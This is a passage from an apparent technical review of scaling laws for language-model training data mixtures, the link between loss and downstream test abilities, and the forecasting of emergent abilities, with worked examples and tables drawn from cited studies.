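Shukor and colleagues then used the additive law to choose mixtures for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens. One mixture minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not in the training text. It gave the lowest loss on OpenHermes and an MMLU score of 37%, compared with 30% for equal shares and 25% for SlimPajama's usual proportions. Guessing would score 25%, so the mixture can affect how early a model begins to do well on a test.

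### Competition for capacity

These formulas describe how the mixture affects loss without explaining it. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer an explanation based on Michaud and colleagues' idea that a model learns separate skills, the most used first. They assume that all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has rare skills of its own. Once a model has learned the shared skills, the specialised ones compete for its remaining capacity. In the symbols used here, the loss on domain i is

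L_i = E_i + A_i/x_i^α_i + B_i/(h_i D)^β_i

Here x_i is the capacity that goes to domain i, and the capacities add up to roughly N. The exponents belong to the domain and don't change with the mixture. Training divides the capacity so as to minimise the average loss on the mixture, which means that a little more capacity would reduce this average equally wherever it went. If every domain has the same α, the result is

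x_i ∝ (h_i A_i)^(1/(1+α))

Adding code to the mixture leaves the model less capacity for web text, so the loss on web text rises even if the amount of it stays the same.

In practice, the best share of training data for each domain often differs from that domain's importance to the developer. The two would match if capacity were all that mattered, because training would then minimise exactly the average loss the developer cares about. Dai and Zheng attribute the difference to the data term, which depends on how many tokens the model has seen from each domain. Extra text helps most where this term is large, so the best mixture shifts towards domains that are harder to learn.

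Suppose two domains are equally important and all exponents are 0.5. With equal shares of the training data, both domains have a model term of 0.30, but the data term is 0.40 for the harder domain and 0.20 for the easier one. If the harder domain's share rises to 80%, it gets 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times as much capacity as the easier one, which is 72% of the total. Its model term falls to 0.30 × √(0.50/0.72) = 0.25, and its data term falls to 0.40 × √(0.50/0.80) = 0.32.

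| Share of harder domain | Its share of capacity | Reducible loss, harder domain | Reducible loss, easier domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.720 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
| 58% | 55% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.596 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.641 |

The best share is about 58%. With 16 times as much data and the same model, the data terms fall to a quarter of their size and the best share drops to 54%. If model size N and data D both grow 16-fold, every term shrinks equally and the best share stays at 58%. In this theory, the best mixture therefore depends on how a developer scales up.

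The example also shows why choosing a mixture is hard. Moving from equal shares to the best mixture lowers the average loss by only 0.004, whereas a badly unbalanced mixture raises it by at least ten times as much. Using a law with an error of 1%, a developer can reliably avoid the bad mixtures but may not be able to identify the best one.

Dai and Zheng tested the theory on 64 existing models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures left out of the fit, the new law's average error was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for Shukor and colleagues' additive law and 6.99% for the exponential law. The absolute errors of the exponential and additive laws were much closer (0.059 and 0.052), so the exponential law's large percentage error probably comes from domains where the loss is low. The new law has five constants per domain, while the additive law has 35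 in this setting, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 64 models.

The law also predicted useful changes in the best mixture. Fitted to 200-million-parameter models trained on 8 billion tokens, it predicted a different best mixture for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. At that scale, the predicted mixture gave a lower loss than the small models' best mixture. In a second test, a law fitted at 122 million parameters gave a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model that matched the additive law's, although the additive law had used much larger models. This is decent evidence that the best mixture changes with scale, at least over a three- to eightfold increase in model size.

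### When equal shares do as well

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared several existing methods for choosing a data mixture with stratified sampling, which gives every domain an equal share. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of SlimPajama's domains and measured the average perplexity across the domains. None of the existing methods beat equal shares on all six combinations.

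| Method | Combinations where it beat equal shares | Worst result (change in perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | +0.6 |
| Exponential law | 4 of 6 | +1.6 |
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | +0.5 |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | +6.9 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | +1.8 |

Grid search tries ten mixtures and keeps the best. Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE use the model's losses or gradients to adjust each domain's share of the data during training. DoReMi and DoGE then average these shares to set the mixture for the final run.

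The methods suffered more from poor estimates than from the formulas themselves. The exponential law explained 99% of the variation in loss when Chen and colleagues fitted it to plenty of full-length runs. In the comparison, it had only ten runs from which to estimate nine constants for each of the seven domains. The adaptive methods used poor estimates of how text from one domain affects the loss on another. Shorter trial runs made the results worse. With these runs, the exponential law's mixture of all seven domains gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares.

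The test also favoured equal shares because Chen and colleagues gave every domain equal weight in the average. In Dai and Zheng's theory, equal shares are close to the best under that weighting unless some domains are much harder to learn. A developer who cares mostly about code would have more to gain from a mixing law.

Later methods address these problems. Chen and colleagues' method, Aioli, trains briefly on mixtures dominated by one domain at a time, measures how each domain's loss changes, and updates the shares throughout the run. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points, or only about 0.01 in loss. Dai and Zheng reduce the number of constants, and their mixtures beat equal shares and those chosen by the older laws in their own experiments.

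Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, let model size and mixture interact. In their law, each kind of text has its own exponent α_i, and its contribution to the loss is proportional to

1/(share^(α_i/(1+α_i)) × N^α_i)

If all the exponents were equal, a larger N would shrink every contribution by the same factor, and the best mixture would stay the same. Because the exponents differ, the best mixture changes with N. As the models grew, the best share of reference and educational text increased, and the best shares of mathematics and code decreased.

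They fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with up to 150 million active parameters. They then trained a model with 1.2 billion active parameters (55 billion in total) on the predicted mixture. Its weighted average score on seven tests was 53.2%, compared with 52.6% for Shukor and colleagues' approach, 51.9% for the exponential law and 49.6% for the best mixture designed by hand. The advantage over the hand-designed mixture is convincing, but the 0.6-point lead over the next-best law is small.

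Such forecasts can easily fail. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) fitted trends for Stack Exchange and Hacker News to small training sets, but the trends did not match the losses at ten times the scale. *RegMix* uses 512 models with 1 million parameters each to choose a mixture for a model a thousand times larger. This works only if mixtures rank nearly the same at both sizes, which the evidence of drift calls into question.

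A mixture chosen for one purpose may also be poor for another. *Chameleon* (2025) trained a 684-million-parameter model on SlimPajama using the mixture that Ye and colleagues had optimised for The Pile. This mixture gave lower perplexity on GitHub than *Chameleon*'s own (4.01 against 4.20) but higher perplexity on books (45.1 against 39.2). *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), lists poor transfer between domains, models and validation sets as a general weakness of these methods, and notes that simple rules such as equal shares remain strong baselines.

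### Modest changes, new domains and new curricula

Predictions are most accurate when the new mixture modestly changes the shares of domains that were all in the fitting runs. Li and colleagues' fitting runs, for example, raised or lowered one domain's share by a fifth at a time. For changes like this, a developer can expect the predicted loss to be within about 1% or 2% of the actual loss for a model several times larger, with bigger errors on some domains. If two mixtures have nearly the same predicted loss, the developer should train a larger model on each before choosing. These laws assume unlimited fresh text, so a scarce domain needs the separate law for repeated data. A small change in the mixture can also abruptly change what a model memorises.

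Adding a new test domain is fairly easy. Shukor and colleagues measured their existing models' losses on OpenHermes and fitted another law, without adding a training domain. A new training domain is harder to add because its coefficients are unknown until some models have trained on it. Even a familiar domain is difficult to handle when its share is zero, because Dai and Zheng's data term is then infinite. They excluded such cases from their fits and left predicting losses on unseen domains to future work.

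A few runs may be enough when the new domain is the only change. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model on four mixtures of The Pile and Python code. They used the results to correctly predict how much Python they could include without raising the loss on The Pile. No experiment described here shows that a developer could predict the effect of a new domain from its text alone.

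A changed curriculum, in which the mixture varies during training, is the least predictable case. The laws of Shukor and colleagues and of Dai and Zheng assume a fixed mixture, so they predict the same loss whether code comes first, last or throughout. But the order can matter a great deal. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small classifiers to add a digit in an image to one in a sound recording. Only examples containing both an image and a recording could teach this task. When these examples came first, the classifiers learned the task and then forgot it. Spreading them throughout training reduced the loss by 0.60, while leaving them until the end reduced it by only 0.15.

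That experiment is far from language modelling, but it shows why total shares may not be enough. A developer can still predict the effect of changing one stage if every trial run has the same earlier stages. Li and colleagues did this for the last 20 billion tokens of training, after ordinary pretraining. Their law can help choose the mixture for that final stage, but it can't predict the effect of moving the same text to the beginning of training.

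## Whether the same loss means the same abilities

A mixing law can forecast the loss for a new data mixture, but developers usually want to know what the model will be able to do. Some researchers hold that two models with the same general loss have the same abilities, however they reached that loss. Others hold that the training corpus matters too, so two models can predict general text equally well and still differ greatly in mathematics or programming. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments that found equal abilities at equal loss kept the training corpus fixed.

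### Equal loss on a fixed corpus

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. The 12 tests, six in English and six in Chinese, covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, exams and school mathematics.

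When Du and colleagues plotted each test score against training loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.80 on MMLU. They also trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and most of the results again fell on a single curve.

On this view, it doesn't matter whether a developer lowers the loss with more parameters or more data. The two FineWeb models with equal loss under Brandfonbrener and colleagues' fit should therefore get the same test scores, even though one is five times larger than the other.

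Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K and its Chinese translation), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If η is the threshold, the score above chance is

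score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f increases as the loss L falls. When the amount of data is fixed, L = E + A/N^α, with the data term included in E. The threshold then implies a minimum model size:

N > (A/(η − E))^(1/α)

An ability that seems to require a certain number of parameters may only require the loss to fall to a certain level. More training data lowers the loss, so a smaller model can reach that level.

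All of these models had the same architecture, tokenizer and corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. Du and colleagues also checked the published results for Llama and Pythia, two families of open models. For Llama, the four model sizes mostly shared one curve on six tests, apart from the largest model early in its training. But they compared each model only with others in its own family. They warn that losses on different training corpora aren't directly comparable, so the threshold of 2.2 can't be applied directly to another corpus or tokenizer. Their results are strong evidence that loss determines ability when the corpus stays the same, but they didn't test what happens when it changes.

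### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

A developer can also forecast a test score through the task loss, the prediction error on the test's correct answers. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models, which it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developer first trains small models and fits a curve from computation to task loss. A second curve, usually S-shaped, then converts task loss to accuracy:

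accuracy = g + (a − g)/(1 + exp(k × (task loss − m)))

Here g is the score from guessing, a is the highest possible score, m is the task loss at the midpoint and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose g = 0.25, a = 1, k = 4 and m = 1. Lowering the task loss from 2.0 to 1.5 raises accuracy from 26% to 34%, and lowering it further to 1.0 raises it to 63%.

Changing the data mixture means refitting the curve from computation to task loss. Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture to predict how a large model would perform on it, then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture to test it. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained on a different mixture, to fit the curve from task loss to accuracy. This works only if models with the same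 task loss have about the same accuracy, whatever text they were trained on.

Meta also found that a small amount of targeted text can help a small model much more than a large one. Adding the practice questions for GSM8K and MATH to the final stage of training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta concluded that the large model didn't need such specific examples, though it may also have had less room to improve.

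### Equal loss on different corpora

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether the training corpus changes the relation between general loss and task loss. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), changing one training choice at a time. A choice that only helps a model learn faster should move it further along the same curve of task loss against general loss, while a choice that changes what the model learns should shift the curve itself.

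Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually had only a small effect, and changing model size, context length, learning rate or weight decay had almost none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform similarly on tests, which agrees with Du and colleagues.

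The table shows three of their Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and about 8 billion training tokens. General loss is the average over five broad corpora, and the other columns give the loss on correct answers. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and the two ARC tests contain school science questions. The version of The Pile used here leaves out copyrighted text.

| Training corpus | General loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Average task loss |
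|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 5.26 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same general loss, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. On MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model gives each token of the correct answer a typical probability of about 11%, while the C4 model gives it about 0.5%. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, so neither model is more capable on every task. The model trained on The Pile has the lowest general loss of the three but a higher average task loss than the FineWeb-Edu model.

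MMLU accounts for about five sixths of the gap in average task loss between FineWeb-Edu and C4. Without MMLU, the gap shrinks to about 0.16. MMLU losses seem unusually sensitive. A slightly smaller FineWeb-Edu model, with 365 million parameters, had a general loss only 0.09 higher, but its MMLU loss was 3.52 instead of 2.24.

Architecture also mattered more in some individual comparisons than in the fitted curves. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Mamba on FineWeb-Edu, its loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower than Llama's, nearly as large as the 0.52 gap between training on FineWeb-Edu and training on C4. Each curve was fitted to hundreds of checkpoints, so the curves are better evidence than any single pair of models. But the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained were small, and some never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, so the results show more about task loss than about useful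 abilities.

Models trained on the same corpus to the same loss are likely to have the same abilities, but other work finds that the training method can make them differ. *Nexus* (2026) changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the network's weights, for models of up to 2.3 billion parameters. The models did better on tests, though their pretraining loss stayed nearly the same. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models that differed only in weight decay had similar pretraining losses but different results on later tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only two values of weight decay, so their finding may not hold for unusual training settings.

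### From web text to code and to tests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted a formula for how progress on one text carries over to another. Their train-to-test law compares two losses of the same model, one on its training corpus (labelled 0) and one on another corpus or a test (labelled 1):

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

E₁|₀ is the lowest loss that a model trained only on corpus 0 could reach on text 1, even with unlimited parameters and data. κ was above 1 from web text to code, which gives the diminishing returns described earlier. It was below 1 for most tests, so each further improvement brought a larger benefit than the last.

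As an example with exaggerated values, let K = 1 and suppose that the reducible loss on web text falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and later from 0.4 to 0.2. With κ = 2, the other loss falls by 0.28 in the first step and 0.12 in the second. With κ = 0.5, it falls by 0.12 and then 0.19. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that tests show growing returns because they resemble rare parts of the training text, which a model learns late.

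A developer who trains only on web text therefore can't assume that programming ability will improve steadily as general loss steadily falls. Because E₁|₀ is high for code, no amount of web text would make up for the missing code.

They also measured the error in forecasts that ignore the corpus. These forecasts assumed that models of 3.3 billion parameters trained on five other corpora would have the same task loss as a FineWeb-Edu model of the same size and token count. They were wrong by an average of 9% on HellaSwag, 25% on ARC-Easy, and 11% to 12% on two parts of MMLU. With eight small models trained on the new corpus, the best loss-to-loss forecasts cut these errors to about 1% on HellaSwag, 10% on ARC-Easy, and 3% and 6% on the two parts of MMLU.

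*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that, with a fixed data mixture and enough computation, accuracy followed a simple function of computation. A model trained only on C4 still improved with scale on general questions, but its results on code and mathematics fell back towards chance.

Published models also show the influence of the corpus. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected data on 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Adding details of architecture and training text to model size and token count improved predictions of test results by 3% to 28%, depending on the test. Training data with about 15% to 25% code gave the best balance between language and programming results. These correlations are weaker evidence about cause than the controlled experiments.

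### How often test scores follow a simple curve

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that general loss predicts test error through an exponential curve. But as Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, this claim is about the average error over many carefully chosen tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at all 46 of that study's tests separately. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

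The other 61% of abilities may still be predictable. A test where scores jump counts as a failure here even if an S-shaped curve would fit the scores well. Some of the tests are also short. One has only 103 four-choice questions, so a model that guesses will typically score about 4 percentage points above or below 25%, which makes a small improvement hard to see. The result supports the advice that developers check each test separately more than it supports the claim that most abilities can't be forecast.

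Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison. At the same loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on the mixed corpus RedPajama did equally well on HellaSwag. When the researchers instead measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so its models predict code poorly, but that hardly affects their common sense. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, RedPajama looked better with one validation text and C4 with the other.

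A model's average loss can depend heavily on the weight given to each domain. In an invented example, model 1 has a loss of 2.70 on web text and 1.40 on code, while model 2 has 2.76 on web text and 0.86 on code.

| Validation text | Loss, model 1 | Loss, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| 90% web text, 10% code | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Half web text, half code | 2.05 | 1.81 |

Either model can look better, depending on the validation corpus. A developer who used the middle row would conclude that the two were equally capable, although model 2 predicts code far better. "Equal general loss" therefore has a clear meaning only when the validation corpus is stated.

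Small differences between experiments can also change the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the 2024 study but improved smoothly in Magnusson and colleagues' models, where the test offered a different number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the same models because the range of losses was too narrow for one to appear.

### Whether task loss settles the disagreement

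Distinguishing general loss from task loss resolves much of the conflict. Models with the same general loss can differ in task loss, which measures how well they predict the answers to a particular test, if they were trained on different corpora. Once task loss is known, the corpus may have little further effect on accuracy. The six corpora studied by Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted this pattern.

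Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested the idea on more models. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model. CommonPile contains only openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with synthetic rewrites. They fitted one curve to predict the loss on MMLU answers from computation, and a second to predict accuracy from that loss. For the second curve, they added an 8-billion-parameter model of their own.

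The second curve also predicted the accuracy of OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which Held and colleagues had left out of the fit. Other organisations trained these models on different data, so this is good evidence that the relation between task loss and accuracy can hold when the training data changes. Similar curves fitted several other multiple-choice tests.

The result depends on the format of the questions. Held and colleagues compared three formats by the share of variation in task loss that scale explained and by the highest accuracy reached.

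| What the model scores | Variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of the answer, with the options shown | 28% | 82.0% |
| The text of the answer, with no options shown | 68% | 57.7% |
| The letter and text together, with the options shown | 61% | 81.3% |

They chose the combined format, which is nearly as accurate as letters alone and much more predictable. A poor format could make an ability look unpredictable even when the model is improving steadily.

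The corpus still affects the first step, from computation to task loss. Held and colleagues describe this with a relative scaling law, in which the ratio of two losses is a power of computation:

L₁/L₂ = G × C^Δ

G sets the initial ratio of the two losses, and Δ is negative if the first loss falls faster. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions at 10^18 operations but only 3% higher at 10^20, so Δ is about −0.05. With DCLM Baseline, a sizeable gap remained at 10^20 operations. More computation can therefore reduce a weakness that comes from the corpus, at a rate that depends on the corpus. The power law can't show that a gap will close and stay closed, because the same trend, if it continued, would eventually push the humanities loss below the science and mathematics loss. Held and colleagues also applied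 the method to statements about AI risk and found that models became more likely to endorse some kinds of statement but not others.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) report evidence against relying on task loss. They studied more than 50 public models from several families, fitting curves to the smaller models and testing them on the larger ones. Predictions from the loss on correct answers were worse than those from the average loss over all tokens of their validation text. They think that differences in training data bias the probabilities of the answers, so models from different families can have the same task loss but different accuracy.

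Their own method gives each token a weight according to how much it reveals about an ability. In a worked solution to a puzzle, for example, a word that depends on reasoning gets a high weight, while a word that any model could guess gets a low one. The capability score is

score = −(1/characters) × Σ w_i × ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

An S-shaped curve then converts this weighted loss to accuracy. A small language model with an extra layer sets the weights w_i. Ge and colleagues used only 550 example texts, and alternated between fitting the curve and adjusting the weights until the predictions matched known test results. The table gives the typical error on the larger models, in percentage points of accuracy (the square root of the published mean squared error). BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and CMMLU is a Chinese exam.

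| Test | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The weighted loss was far better on every test except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. Some of the poor results for task loss may come from how the comparison was done. Many of the models were chat versions, and training for conversation can change the probability of an answer without changing the model's knowledge. On GSM8K, a model normally writes out its working first, so the loss on the final answer alone may be a poor measure of its ability. Held and colleagues also showed that answer format matters.

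Separating task loss from general loss therefore resolves most of the disagreement. For multiple-choice tests in a well-chosen format, a developer can reasonably use the same curve from task loss to accuracy for a new mixture, after checking it on a few models trained on that mixture. For long written answers, or for models trained differently after pretraining, the evidence is too mixed to rely on one curve. Even where the curve holds, the developer has to forecast task loss, which usually requires some runs on the new mixture.

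### Matching the loss to the ability

Weighting tokens is one way to get a better predictor than general loss. Ge and colleagues tested this on two series of their own models, trained on the same sources in different proportions. At equal computation, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH, but the weighted loss predicted the scores to within about one percentage point. However, the researchers had included early checkpoints from both series when they set the weights. The test therefore shows that the method can predict abilities later in training on a known mixture, but not whether it can predict them for an untried mixture.

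A simpler way is to measure loss on text related to the ability of interest, such as code for programming tests. Huang and colleagues did this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) and reported a nearly linear relation between how well models compress such text and how well they do on tests. They compared existing models, so their result didn't show how to choose a mixture of training data.

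Li and colleagues added that step by predicting each test score from several validation losses instead of one average. They then fit a mixture law to the combination of losses that best predicts the score. Fitting the link between losses and scores takes little compute because one training run provides many checkpoints, but fitting the effect of the mixture takes much more because each mixture needs its own run. Together, the two fits forecast accuracy directly from the mixture and the model size.

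A model's average loss also hides how the losses vary from token to token. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's test scores from its earlier scores and the probabilities it gives to 256,000 separate tokens. The network's average error on 66 tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to average loss. The curve had the larger error even though it was given the true future loss and the network was not.

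When Hu and colleagues applied the S-shaped curves to model families with new training data and architectures, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of familiar models. On several tests, a version of the network given only earlier scores made more accurate predictions than one also given the average loss. On HellaSwag, for example, their errors were 0.9 and 1.8 points respectively, while the full network, which uses token-level losses, had an error of 0.5. On MMLU, all three versions had errors of 2.0 to 2.1 points, so token-level losses don't help equally with every ability.

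*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also found a better predictor than average loss when forecasting the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model over one long training run. The typical error was 2 percentage points with a proxy metric, compared with 7 for an S-shaped curve and 13 for an exponential curve based on loss. Like Hu and colleagues' network, which needs scores from the first 20% of a run, this forecast starts from a model already in training. Such methods can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they can't be used until the developer has chosen the data mixture.

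## Whether the onset of a sudden ability can be predicted

Most forecasts of test scores start from a score that has already begun to rise. When every existing model still performs at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, and a developer has to estimate when the score will rise above chance. Several research groups have tried this since 2022. Their forecasts work for short extrapolations, but a change of training data can move the onset by more than the forecast's margin of error.

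### The dispute over metrics

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. One example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the reason it failed. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and about five times as much computation.

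Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. All-or-nothing grading makes steady progress look like a jump. If errors are independent, a model with 70% accuracy per token gets only 3% of ten-token answers right (0.7^10), compared with 35% at 90% accuracy and 90% at 99%. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 3 to 1 to 0.1, with no sudden change.

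Schaeffer and his co-authors examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Small test sets can also hide early progress, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of answering all 100 questions in a test wrong.

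When the metric alone causes a jump, a developer should be able to forecast it fairly easily by extrapolating the accuracy per token and calculating the score from it. But some jumps remain under smoother metrics. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both measures still changed abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Berti and colleagues list other tasks that stay discontinuous, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

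A smooth metric may also be of little help in predicting when an ability will appear. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct answers improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the onset

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a method for models that are still at chance. They fine-tuned each model on examples of the task and found that the ability then appeared at a higher pretraining loss, which means in a weaker model. More examples moved the onset further. They modelled the score as a flat line that bends upwards at a threshold η:

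score = b + m × max(η(n) − L, 0)

η(n) = c + k × (log n)^a

L is the pretraining loss, n is the number of fine-tuning examples, b is the score before the onset, and m is the slope after it. The constants c, k and a describe how fine-tuning moves the threshold. After fitting the formula to fine-tuned models, the researchers set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

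They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, by fitting the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checking it against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would still work. In the table, a lead of 4.3 means the first model with the ability took 4.3 times as much computation as the best model used in the fit.

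| Test | Error with all 3B checkpoints (nats) | Longest lead in computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

These leads are useful, but Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had used models with a thousandth of the computation to forecast scores that were already rising. The fits were also sensitive to which fine-tuning data was sampled. For CommonsenseQA, when the fit used one random sample of the data at each size instead of two, the error was 0.035 nats with one set of samples and 1.56 nats with the other.

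The onset also shifted with the training corpus. The first OpenLLaMA series was trained on RedPajama, and the second on a mixture of RedPajama, filtered web pages and source code from the StarCoder dataset. On MMLU, the first series began to improve at a C4 loss of 2.226 and the second at 2.318, so the second needed less progress on general text before the ability appeared. The second series also used a different tokenizer, so the corpus may not explain the whole gap.

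The forecasts put the two onsets at 2.254 and 2.311, in the right order. However, Snell and colleagues count any forecast within 0.1 nats as a success, and the new corpus had an effect of only 0.092 nats, so a forecast could miss that effect entirely and still count as a success. The forecast for the second series also relied on small models already trained on the second corpus, so the method can compare corpora with little compute but can't predict the onset for a corpus that no model has been trained on.

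Wei and colleagues had seen hints of the same effect. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. PaLM's training data contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, but its architecture also differed, and nobody has separated the effects of data and architecture.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second method of estimating the uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion. The forecast applies only if Meta kept using the Llama 2 data, so Meta's later model with 405 billion parameters can't test it, because that model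 was trained on a different mixture and far more text.

### Chance differences between training runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained in the same way often gain an ability at different points rather than at a single threshold. The researchers trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Near the threshold, the copies fell into two groups, one that had the ability and one that didn't.

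Training a large model many times is too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers took Qwen2.5, an existing model with 500 million parameters, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions, with 80 random restarts for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in training | Result across 80 restarts |
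|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Above 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing scores 25%, so a score near zero means the model didn't produce a valid answer. The experiment therefore mostly shows when a model learns the multiple-choice format, rather than when it gains knowledge. With 10% MMLU questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached chance or better on every restart. The small models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the split. The split didn't appear in the general training loss, where the models formed a single group.

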